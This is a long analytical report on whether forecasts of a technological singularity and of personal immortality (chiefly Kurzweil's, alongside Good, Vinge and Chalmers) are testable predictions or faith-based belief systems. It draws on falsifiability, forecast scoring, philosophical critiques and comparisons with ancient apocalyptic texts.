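# Singularity Forecasts and Promises of Personal Immortality: Testable Predictions or Belief Systems?

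## What is predicted and what it means to test a prediction

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence makes change so fast or so deep that ordinary forecasting fails. Some people who expect it also expect that medicine or computing will soon let people alive today escape death. Critics say these expectations work like a religion, while defenders say they are ordinary forecasts, with dates and evidence.

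Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who has worked on artificial intelligence since the 1960s, puts the singularity and the escape from ageing on one timetable. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he expects AI to reach the human level by 2029, as judged by the Turing test, in which a machine converses by text so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person. He expects the singularity around 2045, when people will have merged with AI and multiplied their mental powers. In a 2025 lecture that MIT News reported in *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, he said that by roughly 2032 scientific progress will give people back a full year of life expectancy for each year they live. This point is usually called longevity escape velocity. *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) reported the same date in July 2026 and described scientists as intrigued but far from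 convinced.

The 2029 prediction is easier to check than the 2045 one. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor have a bet on it, and they wrote their own rules for the Turing test because Alan Turing, who proposed the test in 1950, never specified how to run it. The 2045 prediction has no such rules, and writers also use "singularity" to mean several different things, which makes it harder to test.

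### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil on the singularity

The oldest detailed version is the intelligence explosion. The British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leaving human intelligence far behind. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) thought that human survival depended on building the machine early, and expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century. No one did, but that doesn't refute the mechanism he described, which doesn't depend on the date.

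Good's intelligence explosion does not by itself run to infinity. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separates it from a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. If computing speed doubles every two years of designers' working time, and machines become the designers, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings occur by the end of the fourth year. Speed after *t* years follows 4/(4 − *t*), which has no finite value at *t* = 4 and is therefore a singularity in the mathematical sense. Chalmers grants that physics would stop the process well short of infinity, and he uses "singularity" for Good's more modest claim that machines improve machines until they far exceed people.

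Even the modest claim needs more support than Good gave it. He wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but a machine that can build a better successor might build one that is only slightly better. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that if each generation adds only half the improvement of the one before, a machine can keep improving itself forever without exceeding twice its original intelligence.

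Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, shifted the emphasis from the machines to the people trying to predict what comes after them. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that once minds greater than ours drive events, our models of the future stop working and must be discarded. He thought such minds could come from an intelligent computer, a large network that "wakes up", a very close link between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. His singularity is a failure of human foresight and doesn't require any quantity to become infinite.

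Vinge was unusually careful about the date. A colleague had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for thirty years, and the deadline for such a promise moves each time someone repeats it. So he gave fixed dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described what would happen if he was wrong. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work that ever more complex chips require, and nothing would ever wake up. Performance did not level off, at least relative to price. By Kurzweil's figures, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote *The Singularity is Nearer* as it had in 2005. That removes one reason to doubt Vinge, but it is much weaker evidence than the event itself would be, and the period he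 gave for that runs until 2030.

Kurzweil (2001) bases his forecast on a trend. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, in which each stage supplies better tools for making the next. He argues that when one method reaches its limit, as he expected the shrinking of transistors to do by 2019, another replaces it and growth continues. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. Ten doublings multiply the rate by 1,024. If each decade is counted at its final rate, the twenty-first century contains 20,460 years of progress at the pace of 2000, close to the 20,000 he published. The singularity is the stretch of this curve that looks vertical to an unassisted human.

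Exponential growth, such as 2^*t*, can look vertical but is finite at every date. The same is true of the faster "double exponential" that Kurzweil thinks he sees in computing, where the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Walsh contrasts 2^*t* with 1/(1 − *t*), which goes to infinity at *t* = 1, and concludes that most advocates of a singularity have not predicted one in the mathematical sense. Kurzweil agrees, and in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006) he explains the word as a metaphor from the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can hardly see. The objection that nothing real becomes infinite is fair against the speed explosion taken literally, but it does not apply to what Good, Vinge and Kurzweil predicted.

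The three have something in common. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a London think tank, finds superintelligence, acceleration and a sharp break with the past in every careful account. But Eden also finds that "singularity" refers to two quite different scenarios. Either machines become superintelligent and people may lose control of them, or people become superintelligent by merging with their technology. The difference matters a great deal to anyone hoping to live forever.

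### Three ways not to die

People who promise personal survival propose three routes. The first is to halt or reverse ageing in the living body. The second is mind uploading, which means copying the organisation of a brain into a computer, where the person is supposed to live on. The third and most ambitious is to re-create people who have already died, which would require a machine to infer a person from whatever remains, such as letters, recordings and other people's memories. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, an article on a newspaper interview with Kurzweil, included this last promise in its headline.

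None of them follows from the singularity alone. Vinge thought the physical extinction of the human race was one possible result, and he mentioned immortality only when asking what people might get if their most extravagant hopes could be met. Chalmers likewise lists a cure for all known diseases among the potential benefits and an end to the human race among the potential dangers. Each route to immortality requires something besides very intelligent machines, and that requirement differs from route to route.

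To end ageing, a superintelligence would have to find treatments that work in humans, and someone would have to establish that they work, which ordinarily means waiting to see whether patients stay healthy. Kurzweil told his MIT audience that simulated "digital trials" will replace human ones. His date for escape velocity depends on that assumption, which is a claim about biology as much as about computers. Medicine could also, in principle, end ageing without an intelligence explosion, and in Kurzweil's own timetable it does so some thirteen years before the singularity. Ending ageing would not make people immortal, since they could still die in accidents.

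Uploading needs philosophical premises as well as technical ones. In his argument for superintelligence, Chalmers measures intelligence only by behaviour, and he notes that the conclusion would matter whether or not the machines were conscious. That approach is sensible for asking how machines will affect the world, but someone who hopes to survive as an upload also needs the upload to be conscious and to be the same person. Chalmers treats those two questions separately. Kurzweil's affirmative answer rests on patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information and survives wherever that pattern runs. Re-creating the dead requires the same premises and also that enough of the pattern outlasted the brain.

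If our models fail at the singularity, as in Vinge's version, they fail for optimistic predictions too, and nobody can now promise that the world afterwards will contain immortal people. Such a promise needs the more confident position that Kurzweil took in 2001, when he saw this difficulty but held that people can already make "meaningful statements about the nature of life after the Singularity". By 2024 he was more guarded, and granted in *The Singularity is Nearer* that no one can say with confidence what life will be like afterwards.

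### What would count against a forecast

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a claim belongs to science only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would conflict with it. The statement that somebody will someday build a machine more intelligent than any person may well be true, but it is not falsifiable, because however many years pass without such a machine, one could still be built later. Adding a deadline, such as 2030, and a way to recognise the machine would make it falsifiable, because the deadline could then pass without such a machine.

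A forecast's conditions matter as much as its date. Chalmers argues that superintelligence will come within centuries "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, disinclination or deliberate prevention. He doesn't count everything that might stop a singularity as a defeater, because he would then be claiming little more than that it will happen unless it doesn't. Limiting the defeaters is good practice, but his timing is so cautious that nobody now alive is likely to see the forecast fail.

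Many forecasts are stated as probabilities, so they do not rule out any outcome. Good wrote "more probable than not". If he meant 55 per cent, he left a 45 per cent chance that the century would end without his machine, so its absence hardly refutes him. A single outcome can refute only a probability of exactly zero or one. But a forecaster's record can be tested by collecting all the occasions on which they said 70 per cent and checking whether the event happened about seven times in ten. A forecaster who passes this test at every level of confidence is well calibrated.

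The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is a common measure of forecasting performance. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gives 90 per cent to one event, 70 per cent to another and 20 per cent to a third, and only the first happens, the squared errors are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, and the score is 0.18. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25.

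The score squares the error so that forecasters do best by stating an event's true chance. If that chance is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*, so overconfidence and underconfidence both worsen the score in the long run.

Scoring forecasts works for questions that come up often and have clear answers. The singularity is one event, so before 2045 the people predicting it can only be scored on other questions. Kurzweil has published enough dated predictions for others to try this, but the results are disputed. Scoring rules can't determine how much a good record of predicting computer chip prices should raise confidence in a prediction that death will be defeated, so that remains a matter of judgement.

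### How a forecast can survive its own failure

Popper also noticed that defenders can make a testable claim untestable. His example was Marxism. He thought it had begun with testable predictions, but that its followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree.

The simplest way to save a prediction from failing is to move its date. The Independent's *Google's AI prophet fast tracks singularity prediction* quotes Kurzweil, in 2024, expecting longevity escape velocity within five years, by 2029. A year later, at MIT, he put it at roughly 2032. A forecaster who learns something new ought to revise, but if only the latest version counts, a date postponed by three years every year or two never arrives. The earlier forecast should therefore be scored too. Some of Kurzweil's dates have not moved. In 2024 he told Science Friday, an American radio programme, that he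 was keeping 2029 for the Turing test and 2045 for the singularity, dates he had first published in 1999 and 2005.

The wording of a prediction can also change while its date stays the same. In Kurzweil's book, the 2029 prediction concerns a conversation by text, but USC's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as claiming that AI will by then "do everything that any human being can do". A program that could talk like a person but not repair a boiler would pass the conversation test and fail the broader claim, so an admirer and a critic could each choose the wording that suited them.

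The 2045 prediction is even less precise. According to the same USC chapter, Kurzweil predicts that human intelligence will multiply a billionfold by that year, whereas at MIT he said a millionfold. The figures differ by a factor of a thousand, and neither comes with a way to measure it. Walsh observes that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale one chooses, since the same growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Kurzweil's 2005 definition of the singularity, reproduced in MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011), is a future period in which change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. One could argue that the steam engine did that. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* questions why the upheavals he predicts for the early 2030s would not already qualify. The definition is so broad that a believer could say the singularity came early,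 came on time or is still on its way, and an opponent could deny it indefinitely.

The escape velocity prediction also has a loophole. Kurzweil told the MIT audience that the gains will "start" with the people who are most diligent about their health. That may be true of any new treatment, but it means that death rates in the general population could look much the same in 2033 as they do today without refuting the prediction, unless someone specifies beforehand who counts as diligent and how many extra years they should live.

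### What a claim says and what it does for people

Whether a claim can be shown to be false depends on its content, not on why people hold it or what they get from it. In this report, a belief system is a set of convictions that gives its holders meaning, hope and community, and that may survive contrary evidence. Convictions that fit this definition may be true or false.

Kurzweil's forecasts have served as both a planning tool and a consolation. According to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, he began tracking computing trends because, as an inventor, he wanted to know what hardware would exist by the time a product was ready. He later used the same trends to support a hope about death. In passages the magazine quotes, he describes death as taking away all the things that give life meaning.

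A claim can be both a testable forecast and part of a belief system. Given a few definitions, an actuary could check the claim "By 2032 medicine will give back a year for every year lived", and a frightened person could live by it. A critic who shows that the prediction comforts people has not shown that it is false. Eden complains, with some justification, that people have used phrases like "rapture of the nerds" to dismiss arguments about AI that nobody had answered. A defender who points to the dates and graphs has shown that the claim can be tested, but its believers might still hold on to it if it failed. Evidence about chips, cells and death rates helps test the prediction itself. Finding out what role it plays for believers requires observing them, especially in the year after a predicted date has passed.

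## Philosophical arguments over whether the belief rests on faith

Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argued in 2012 that belief in the singularity is a form of fideism, meaning that it is held on faith, without adequate support from reason or evidence. Their chapter, *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, appeared in Eden, Moor and colleagues' collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. They think philosophers can take fideism seriously in religion, but doubt that it has any place in science and engineering.

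"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" assesses only the prediction that machines vastly more intelligent than people will arrive within a century. The paper sets aside, in a note, the hope that people will one day live without biological bodies, so its verdict does not cover immortality. Diane Proudfoot discusses that hope in another chapter of the same book.

### The charge of fideism

"Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic" considers events that are weighty, unseen and temporally removed. An event is weighty if knowing that it was coming would make rational people change their beliefs and behaviour a good deal. It is unseen if it involves beings that nobody can yet see, and temporally removed if it lies beyond the recent past or the immediate future. The paper's main examples are Christian miracles such as the Resurrection. It argues that the singularity has the same features, so people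 who believe in it must give the same sorts of reasons for their belief, but it does not claim that the singularity is supernatural.

They grade reasons on a nine-point scale borrowed from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, which runs from "certainly false" to "certain". Propositions in the middle are "counterbalanced", meaning a rational person would not bet on them either way. The levels above that are "probable", "beyond reasonable doubt", "evident" and "certain". It is certain that 1 = 1, but only evident that there is a cup in front of you, because you might be hallucinating. "Beyond reasonable doubt" is roughly what an American jury needs for a murder conviction.

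The scale yields three ways to hold a belief about such an event. Rationalists have a logically valid argument whose premises are all at least probable. Empiricists have perceived the event or the beings directly, or reason validly from what they perceived. Fideists believe even though every argument they have contains at least one premise that is counterbalanced or worse. This definition relies on the rule that an argument is only as strong as its weakest premise, so two excellent premises cannot make up for one that is counterbalanced.

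Nobody has perceived a superintelligent machine, so believers need a valid argument with probable premises to justify their belief. Bringsjord and colleagues agree that Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, in Chalmers's formulation, is valid, but they deny that its premises are probable. They conclude by elimination that believers are fideists, meaning that their belief rests on faith.

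### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers defines AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ as one more intelligent than any person, and AI++ as one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

- **Equivalence:** there will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
- **Extension:** if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
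- **Amplification:** if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Defeaters are the disasters, disinclination or deliberate prevention that he allows for.

Chalmers argues for equivalence in two ways. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, which would give them AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. He admits that evolution might have needed enormous luck.

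Whether human-level AI can be improved into something smarter depends on how people build it. Human reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process so that it produces geniuses, and a more accurate copy of an ordinary brain would still be ordinary. But people nearly always find ways to improve computer programs and learning methods. Chalmers expects one of these to produce AI, either first or soon after another method does.

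Amplification depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine that is more intelligent than its designer by some margin can then design a machine that exceeds it by at least as much, and enough repetitions lead to AI++. Chalmers considers this thesis the most crucial assumption. It could fail if each gain is smaller than the last, as in Walsh's example, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers.

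Bringsjord and colleagues restate these premises without the defeaters and time limits, which makes the premises harder to defend. They also remark that they have not seen anyone who proclaims superintelligence call it merely probable. But Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one-half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

### Could a mind exceed every computer?

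The authors' technical objection is to equivalence. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite list of rules and never runs out of memory. Ordinary computers can compute only what some Turing machine can, but mathematicians have defined stronger machines, such as one that completes infinitely many steps and then carries on. The authors suppose that human minds have such extra power, that AI lacks it, and that the process of building AI cannot add it. AI would then never reach the human level. These suppositions do not contradict each other, so equivalence is not certain.

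The axioms of mathematics do not guarantee that brains are equivalent to Turing machines, but this proves very little, because they do not guarantee that the sun will rise tomorrow either. The chapter also claims that the same reasoning keeps equivalence from being beyond reasonable doubt, which does not follow. A defence lawyer can always tell a consistent story in which somebody framed the accused, but a jury wants some reason to think it happened. Reasonable doubt about equivalence would likewise require evidence that brains exceed Turing machines, and for that the chapter only refers readers to earlier work by Selmer Bringsjord and others.

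Michael Anissimov, a futurist who wrote one of the published replies, sees the objection as another case of people assuming that humans are special, as they once did in believing that they had souls and were separate from other animals. He argues that intelligence is a bundle of rough step-by-step procedures, and that a Turing machine can carry out any such procedure. The second claim, the Church–Turing thesis, is very widely accepted. Those who raise the objection reject the first, and Anissimov grants that not everyone in cognitive science accepts it.

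Chalmers's better answer is that AI need not be a Turing machine. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks that human thought depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Even if he is right, engineers might build a machine that uses those processes. Equivalence would be in serious doubt only if thinking required something that nobody could build or imitate, such as a nonphysical mind acting on the brain. Chalmers sees little evidence for that but does not consider the question settled.

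Others have tried to rule out human-level AI without appealing to infinite machines. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that nobody can perfectly model a system as complex as the human brain and nerves. Rapaport replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that they have shown only that it is impossible in practice with today's mathematics.

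### Uncertainty and faith

Both sides agree that the singularity is uncertain, but so are most reasonable beliefs about the future. For example, a virologist in 2010 might have expected a new virus to cause a pandemic within a few decades. That event was weighty, involved something nobody had seen, and was some way off. The virologist could not prove or perceive it, but had good evidence from earlier pandemics. Under the criteria used to call belief in the singularity fideistic, the virologist's belief avoids that label only because its premises were probable. The same is true of any forecast, since nobody can perceive the future. Whether belief in the singularity is fideistic therefore depends entirely on whether its premises are probable, and comparing it with belief in miracles does not help to decide that.

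The chapter offers much less on this question. It points out that AI has roots going back to Aristotle and that machines still could not program as well as a mediocre novice, but concedes that this "isn't much of an argument". It then makes the more principled argument that believers cannot know that machines will probably exceed human intelligence unless they know what the difference would consist in. It reports that a search of the literature found no account of this difference, and calls for one stated in terms of which functions each kind of machine can compute.

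That standard is wrong because a home computer from 1980, given enough time and memory, can compute every function that a modern data centre can, yet nobody would call them equally capable. In the paper being criticised, Chalmers had also shown how to make the argument without the word "intelligence". It requires an ability, perhaps programming, that helps its possessor build systems with more of that ability, and a second ability that people care about, such as a kind of reasoning, that increases along with the first. Vinge's reply gives a simpler example, a machine that passes a demanding Turing test and then runs much faster. The critics say that speed alone does not impress them, but a machine that did a year's research in an afternoon would change the world, whatever philosophers called it.

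Vinge also thinks proof is the wrong thing to ask for, since pure reasoning is "not much use outside of mathematics". He recommends writing several scenarios, identifying the symptoms and benchmarks that would go with each, and watching for them. He does not mind if some of the people involved act on faith, because he says that without entrepreneurs who do, there would be fewer failures but also fewer innovations.

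### A milestone that machines have passed

The chapter makes one claim that anyone could check, that no machine in 2012 could take a standard mathematical description of a function on the natural numbers and produce a program to compute it, even for functions as simple as those in introductory programming courses. Bringsjord and colleagues used this as evidence that machines were not approaching human problem-solving. Vinge liked this task as a milestone and asked to hear more. He thought it sounded feasible with 2012 computers and software, at least at a level competitive with people.

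AI systems in 2026 routinely write programs from a description of a function. If someone describes *f*(*n*) as the number of primes below *n*, they write a working program in seconds, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The fair reading of the milestone is that it covers the kind of function set in a programming class. Taken literally, it covers any function, and nobody could meet it, because Turing proved in 1936 that no program can compute certain well-defined functions, such as the one that equals 1 if the *n*th program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. The claim that a sharp toddler is far better at conversation than any machine is also out of date. And AI that improves AI, once philosophical speculation, is now a priority for researchers, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

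Part of this dispute was therefore about facts, and the sceptics' evidence on those facts no longer holds. This does not show that believers had good evidence in 2012, because they may have guessed correctly by luck. It also might not change the authors' minds. They expected computers to coordinate all the world's driving soon enough, but said in advance that such machines would be "just fast processors". Vinge complained that people call milestones trivial once machines have reached them. If sceptics always do this, their position is as hard to refute as a prediction with no date.

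### Putting numbers on the premises

Instead of asking whether each premise counts as probable, one can estimate how probable it is. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, divides Vinge's prediction into three steps. Step A is that people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years. Step B is that those computers rapidly and repeatedly make themselves more intelligent. Step C is that the world becomes unrecognisable as a result. Since C requires B and B requires A, the probability of the singularity is

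p(C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B).

For each step, Nielsen gives the range of values he thinks a reasonable person could hold, and a narrower range for people with moderate views, rather than defending a single value.

| Step | Lowest reasonable | Lowest moderate | Highest moderate | Highest reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B given A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
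| C given B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| All three multiplied | 0.2% | 1.2% | 51.2% | 72.9% |

He avoids extreme values because, he argues, nobody understands brains or computer intelligence well enough to justify them. People are also usually overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, subjects who said they were 100 per cent certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 per cent of the time.

Multiplying the probabilities shows a fault in the weakest-link rule. Someone who gives each of three steps a probability of 0.7 thinks every premise is probable, so they are not a fideist by the paper's definition. But 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.343, so this person should think that the singularity probably won't happen. Three equal steps would each need a probability of about 0.79 to make the conclusion more likely than not. The rule is therefore too lenient, because it can miss believers whose own estimates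 don't support their belief. It also doesn't account for someone who puts the singularity at 5 per cent and wants governments to prepare for it, who doesn't believe it will happen and doesn't need faith to take it seriously.

Nielsen's lower limit depends on the number of steps, which makes it less reliable than it looks. If he had split B into two steps and allowed a minimum of 0.1 for each, the lowest reasonable figure would have been 0.02 per cent. The method is better for showing where people disagree. If progress since 2011 had persuaded everyone to set p(A) at 0.9, the moderate range would run from 5.4 to 57.6 per cent. That is still very wide, but the people at its two ends would disagree only about what happens after machines reach the human level.

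### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, focuses on that later stage. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence would then grow faster and faster until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. He considers this an extraordinary claim, which starts with a low probability and needs very strong evidence.

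One reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern known as Moore's law, but the research effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad expects AI systems that do research to face the same problem, because it comes from the subject and not from the people studying it.

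Bottlenecks are another obstacle to rapid progress. If machines eliminate nine hours of a ten-hour job, the job still takes an hour, so it is only ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight. Physical limits will also slow progress, as transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

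Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and other areas, exponential increases in computing have brought at best linear gains in performance. The chess and Go figures are weaker evidence than they seem because they are Elo ratings. Every 400 points on the Elo scale multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so linear growth in the rating means exponential growth in the odds.

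Thorstad argues persuasively that the proportionality thesis has little support. Chalmers's evidence is that Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person, with only fairly small differences in design ability, designed nothing of importance. This is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

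He makes a similar complaint about the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines the rate at which intelligence grows as the design effort going into AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. His intelligence explosion requires this difficulty to fall as intelligence rises. Bostrom based the claim that it would fall on the history of computing, assuming that capacity had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, but the effort had increased eighteenfold.

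### Replies to Thorstad

Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson answer the recent critics in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They separate a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they consider much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. They also model mathematically when strong growth would occur.

In models of this kind, progress can speed up even while ideas get harder to find. If each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before, but also lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, then the next doubling takes about 71% as long as the last one (1.41 ÷ 2). Progress accelerates whenever the research required grows by less than a factor of two per doubling.

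Whether progress accelerates is an empirical question, and the evidence is not decisive. Modellers use *r* for the number of times efficiency doubles when total research doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. For programs that solve linear programming problems, a common type of optimisation, one estimate cited by Kirk-Giannini and Davidson has a 90 per cent range from 0.82 to 2.42. At the bottom of that range, each doubling of efficiency takes about 16 per cent longer than the last, and at the top it takes about a third less time.

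The model also assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the amount of research. Kirk-Giannini defends this by imagining a laboratory that can copy its star researcher, Ava. Each copy would be as good as Ava, whereas new employees would on average be worse. A critic replied that the copies would all share Ava's blind spots, and that science advances through disagreement. Others doubt that extra researchers would help much without extra computers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains their view that new ideas eventually need testing in experiments that use a lot of computing power.

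*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that a literal singularity would require the lengths of all the improvement cycles to add up to a finite time while the gains add up to infinity. If the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n* years, the total time is infinite and there is no singularity, however large the gains. If it takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, the total is just over 100 years, and gains as small as 1/*n* are enough. Every part of the cycle, including any experiments and chip-making, would have to become almost instantaneous, which supports Thorstad's position. But the paper also identifies growth that is faster than exponential and never becomes infinite, which could still be cause for concern. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that rapid changes affecting safety are credible.

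Thorstad's case is strong against anyone who is confident that an intelligence explosion will happen, but much weaker against someone who gives it a modest probability. His low starting probability is also a judgement, and Nielsen would want him to defend it.

### Cosmic purpose and film robots

Some versions of the belief lack support because no evidence could bear on them. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Bess finds in Kurzweil's work a story in which the universe develops towards a goal, as an acorn develops into an oak, and humanity finally spreads mind through all matter. Bess calls such stories "neither verifiable nor falsifiable", because checking one would require seeing the whole of history from outside. He is right that the claim of purpose can't be tested, since even if thinking machines did fill the universe, that would not show that this had been its goal.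 But Kurzweil could give up that claim and keep his prediction for 2029.

Eden makes a different distinction, between careful singularity hypotheses and "pulp" ones, meaning films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* in which hostile machines turn on humanity. Eden denies that the pulp versions are scientific hypotheses and complains that critics often attack them instead of the careful ones, which mostly warn of machines that are indifferent to people. This distinction sorts singularity stories by plausibility rather than testability. *Terminator 2* dates its machine takeover to August 1997, which makes it testable and false, while some scholarly versions give no date.

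A narrow definition can make a scholarly version of the singularity claim more testable. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) uses the literal, mathematical sense of "singularity" and proposes conditions that people can check against records of electricity use, data bandwidth and benchmark scores.

Analysing an argument can show how well it supports a belief at a given time, but not whether the belief will come true or why people hold it. Bringsjord and colleagues say that the singularity may happen even if everyone who expects it is a fideist. Someone might find no fault in Chalmers's premises and still expect the singularity mainly because they are afraid to die.

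## Comparisons with religious expectations of the end

Critics who call belief in the singularity a religion usually mean an apocalyptic one. In its original sense, an apocalypse is a text in which God reveals how he will end the present world and give the faithful a better one. Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, compared Jewish and Christian apocalypses with popular books about robots and AI, and called the outlook of the modern books "Apocalyptic AI".

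### What Geraci compared

Four modern books are central to Geraci's work. Hans Moravec, who did pioneering research on mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). Kurzweil wrote *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) compares these books with the Book of Revelation, the letters of Paul, and the Jewish works 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch, which are not in most Bibles.

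Two years earlier, Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, had identified three features of the ancient movements. Believers felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. A fuller definition by Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, adds a universe with two opposed sides, which were good and evil for the ancient writers and are mind and body, or software and hardware, for Moravec and Kurzweil.

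Believers feel alienated because the wrong side is winning. Geraci's *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI* quotes a line from 1 Enoch in which the faithful "hoped to be the head and have become the tail". Moravec complained that people learn slowly and then die, and he thought the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" was the worst part of dying. In the ancient texts the new world is God's kingdom, which people enter in angelic bodies, while in the modern ones it is a universe full of computation, which they enter as uploads. The ancient and modern divisions between the two sides match only loosely, though. Geraci notes that most ancient believers objected to sinful people's bodies, not to bodies in general, whereas Moravec considered any biological body a handicap.

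Geraci chose these books for their public influence, so they are poor evidence of what AI researchers believe. Even the popular authors disagree with one another; Kevin Warwick, a British engineer, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. In Geraci's survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 per cent had read at least one book of this kind. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci they had never discussed the claims. He accepts that Western robotics research does not depend on the claims.

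### Two descriptions of a better body

2 Baruch was written between about 70 and 100 CE, according to scholarly estimates on Intertextual Bible. In the translation on Wesley Center Online, Baruch asks God whether the risen dead will again put on "these entrammelling members", limbs that hold them back. Kurzweil likewise complains that our "version 1.0 biological bodies" are frail and break down in many ways in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, published online by the Kurzweil Library.

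Baruch learns that for the saved "time shall no longer age them", and Kurzweil writes that "we will be able to live as long as we want". The saved will also "be changed into every form they desire", and Kurzweil expects that in virtual reality "we can be a different person both physically and emotionally". In both texts, complaints about the body are followed by the promise of an end to ageing and then of a choice of shape, although Kurzweil's last promise comes twenty pages after the other two elements.

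The differences are just as clear. In 2 Baruch the new body is a reward for people who kept God's law, and everyone else wastes away in torment. Kurzweil describes no judgement. He calls the coming period "neither utopian nor dystopian" and warns that it will also make people better at acting on their destructive impulses. Baruch tells God, "the end of the seasons you alone know", whereas Kurzweil gave dates, expecting supercomputers powerful enough to emulate human intelligence by 2010 and adequate software by the mid-2020s. Berliner Gazette's *Artificial Revelations Between Enchantment and Enhancement* quotes Geraci as calling the two sets of promises "almost identical". These passages promise much the same things, but they differ on who will provide them and what people must do to deserve them.

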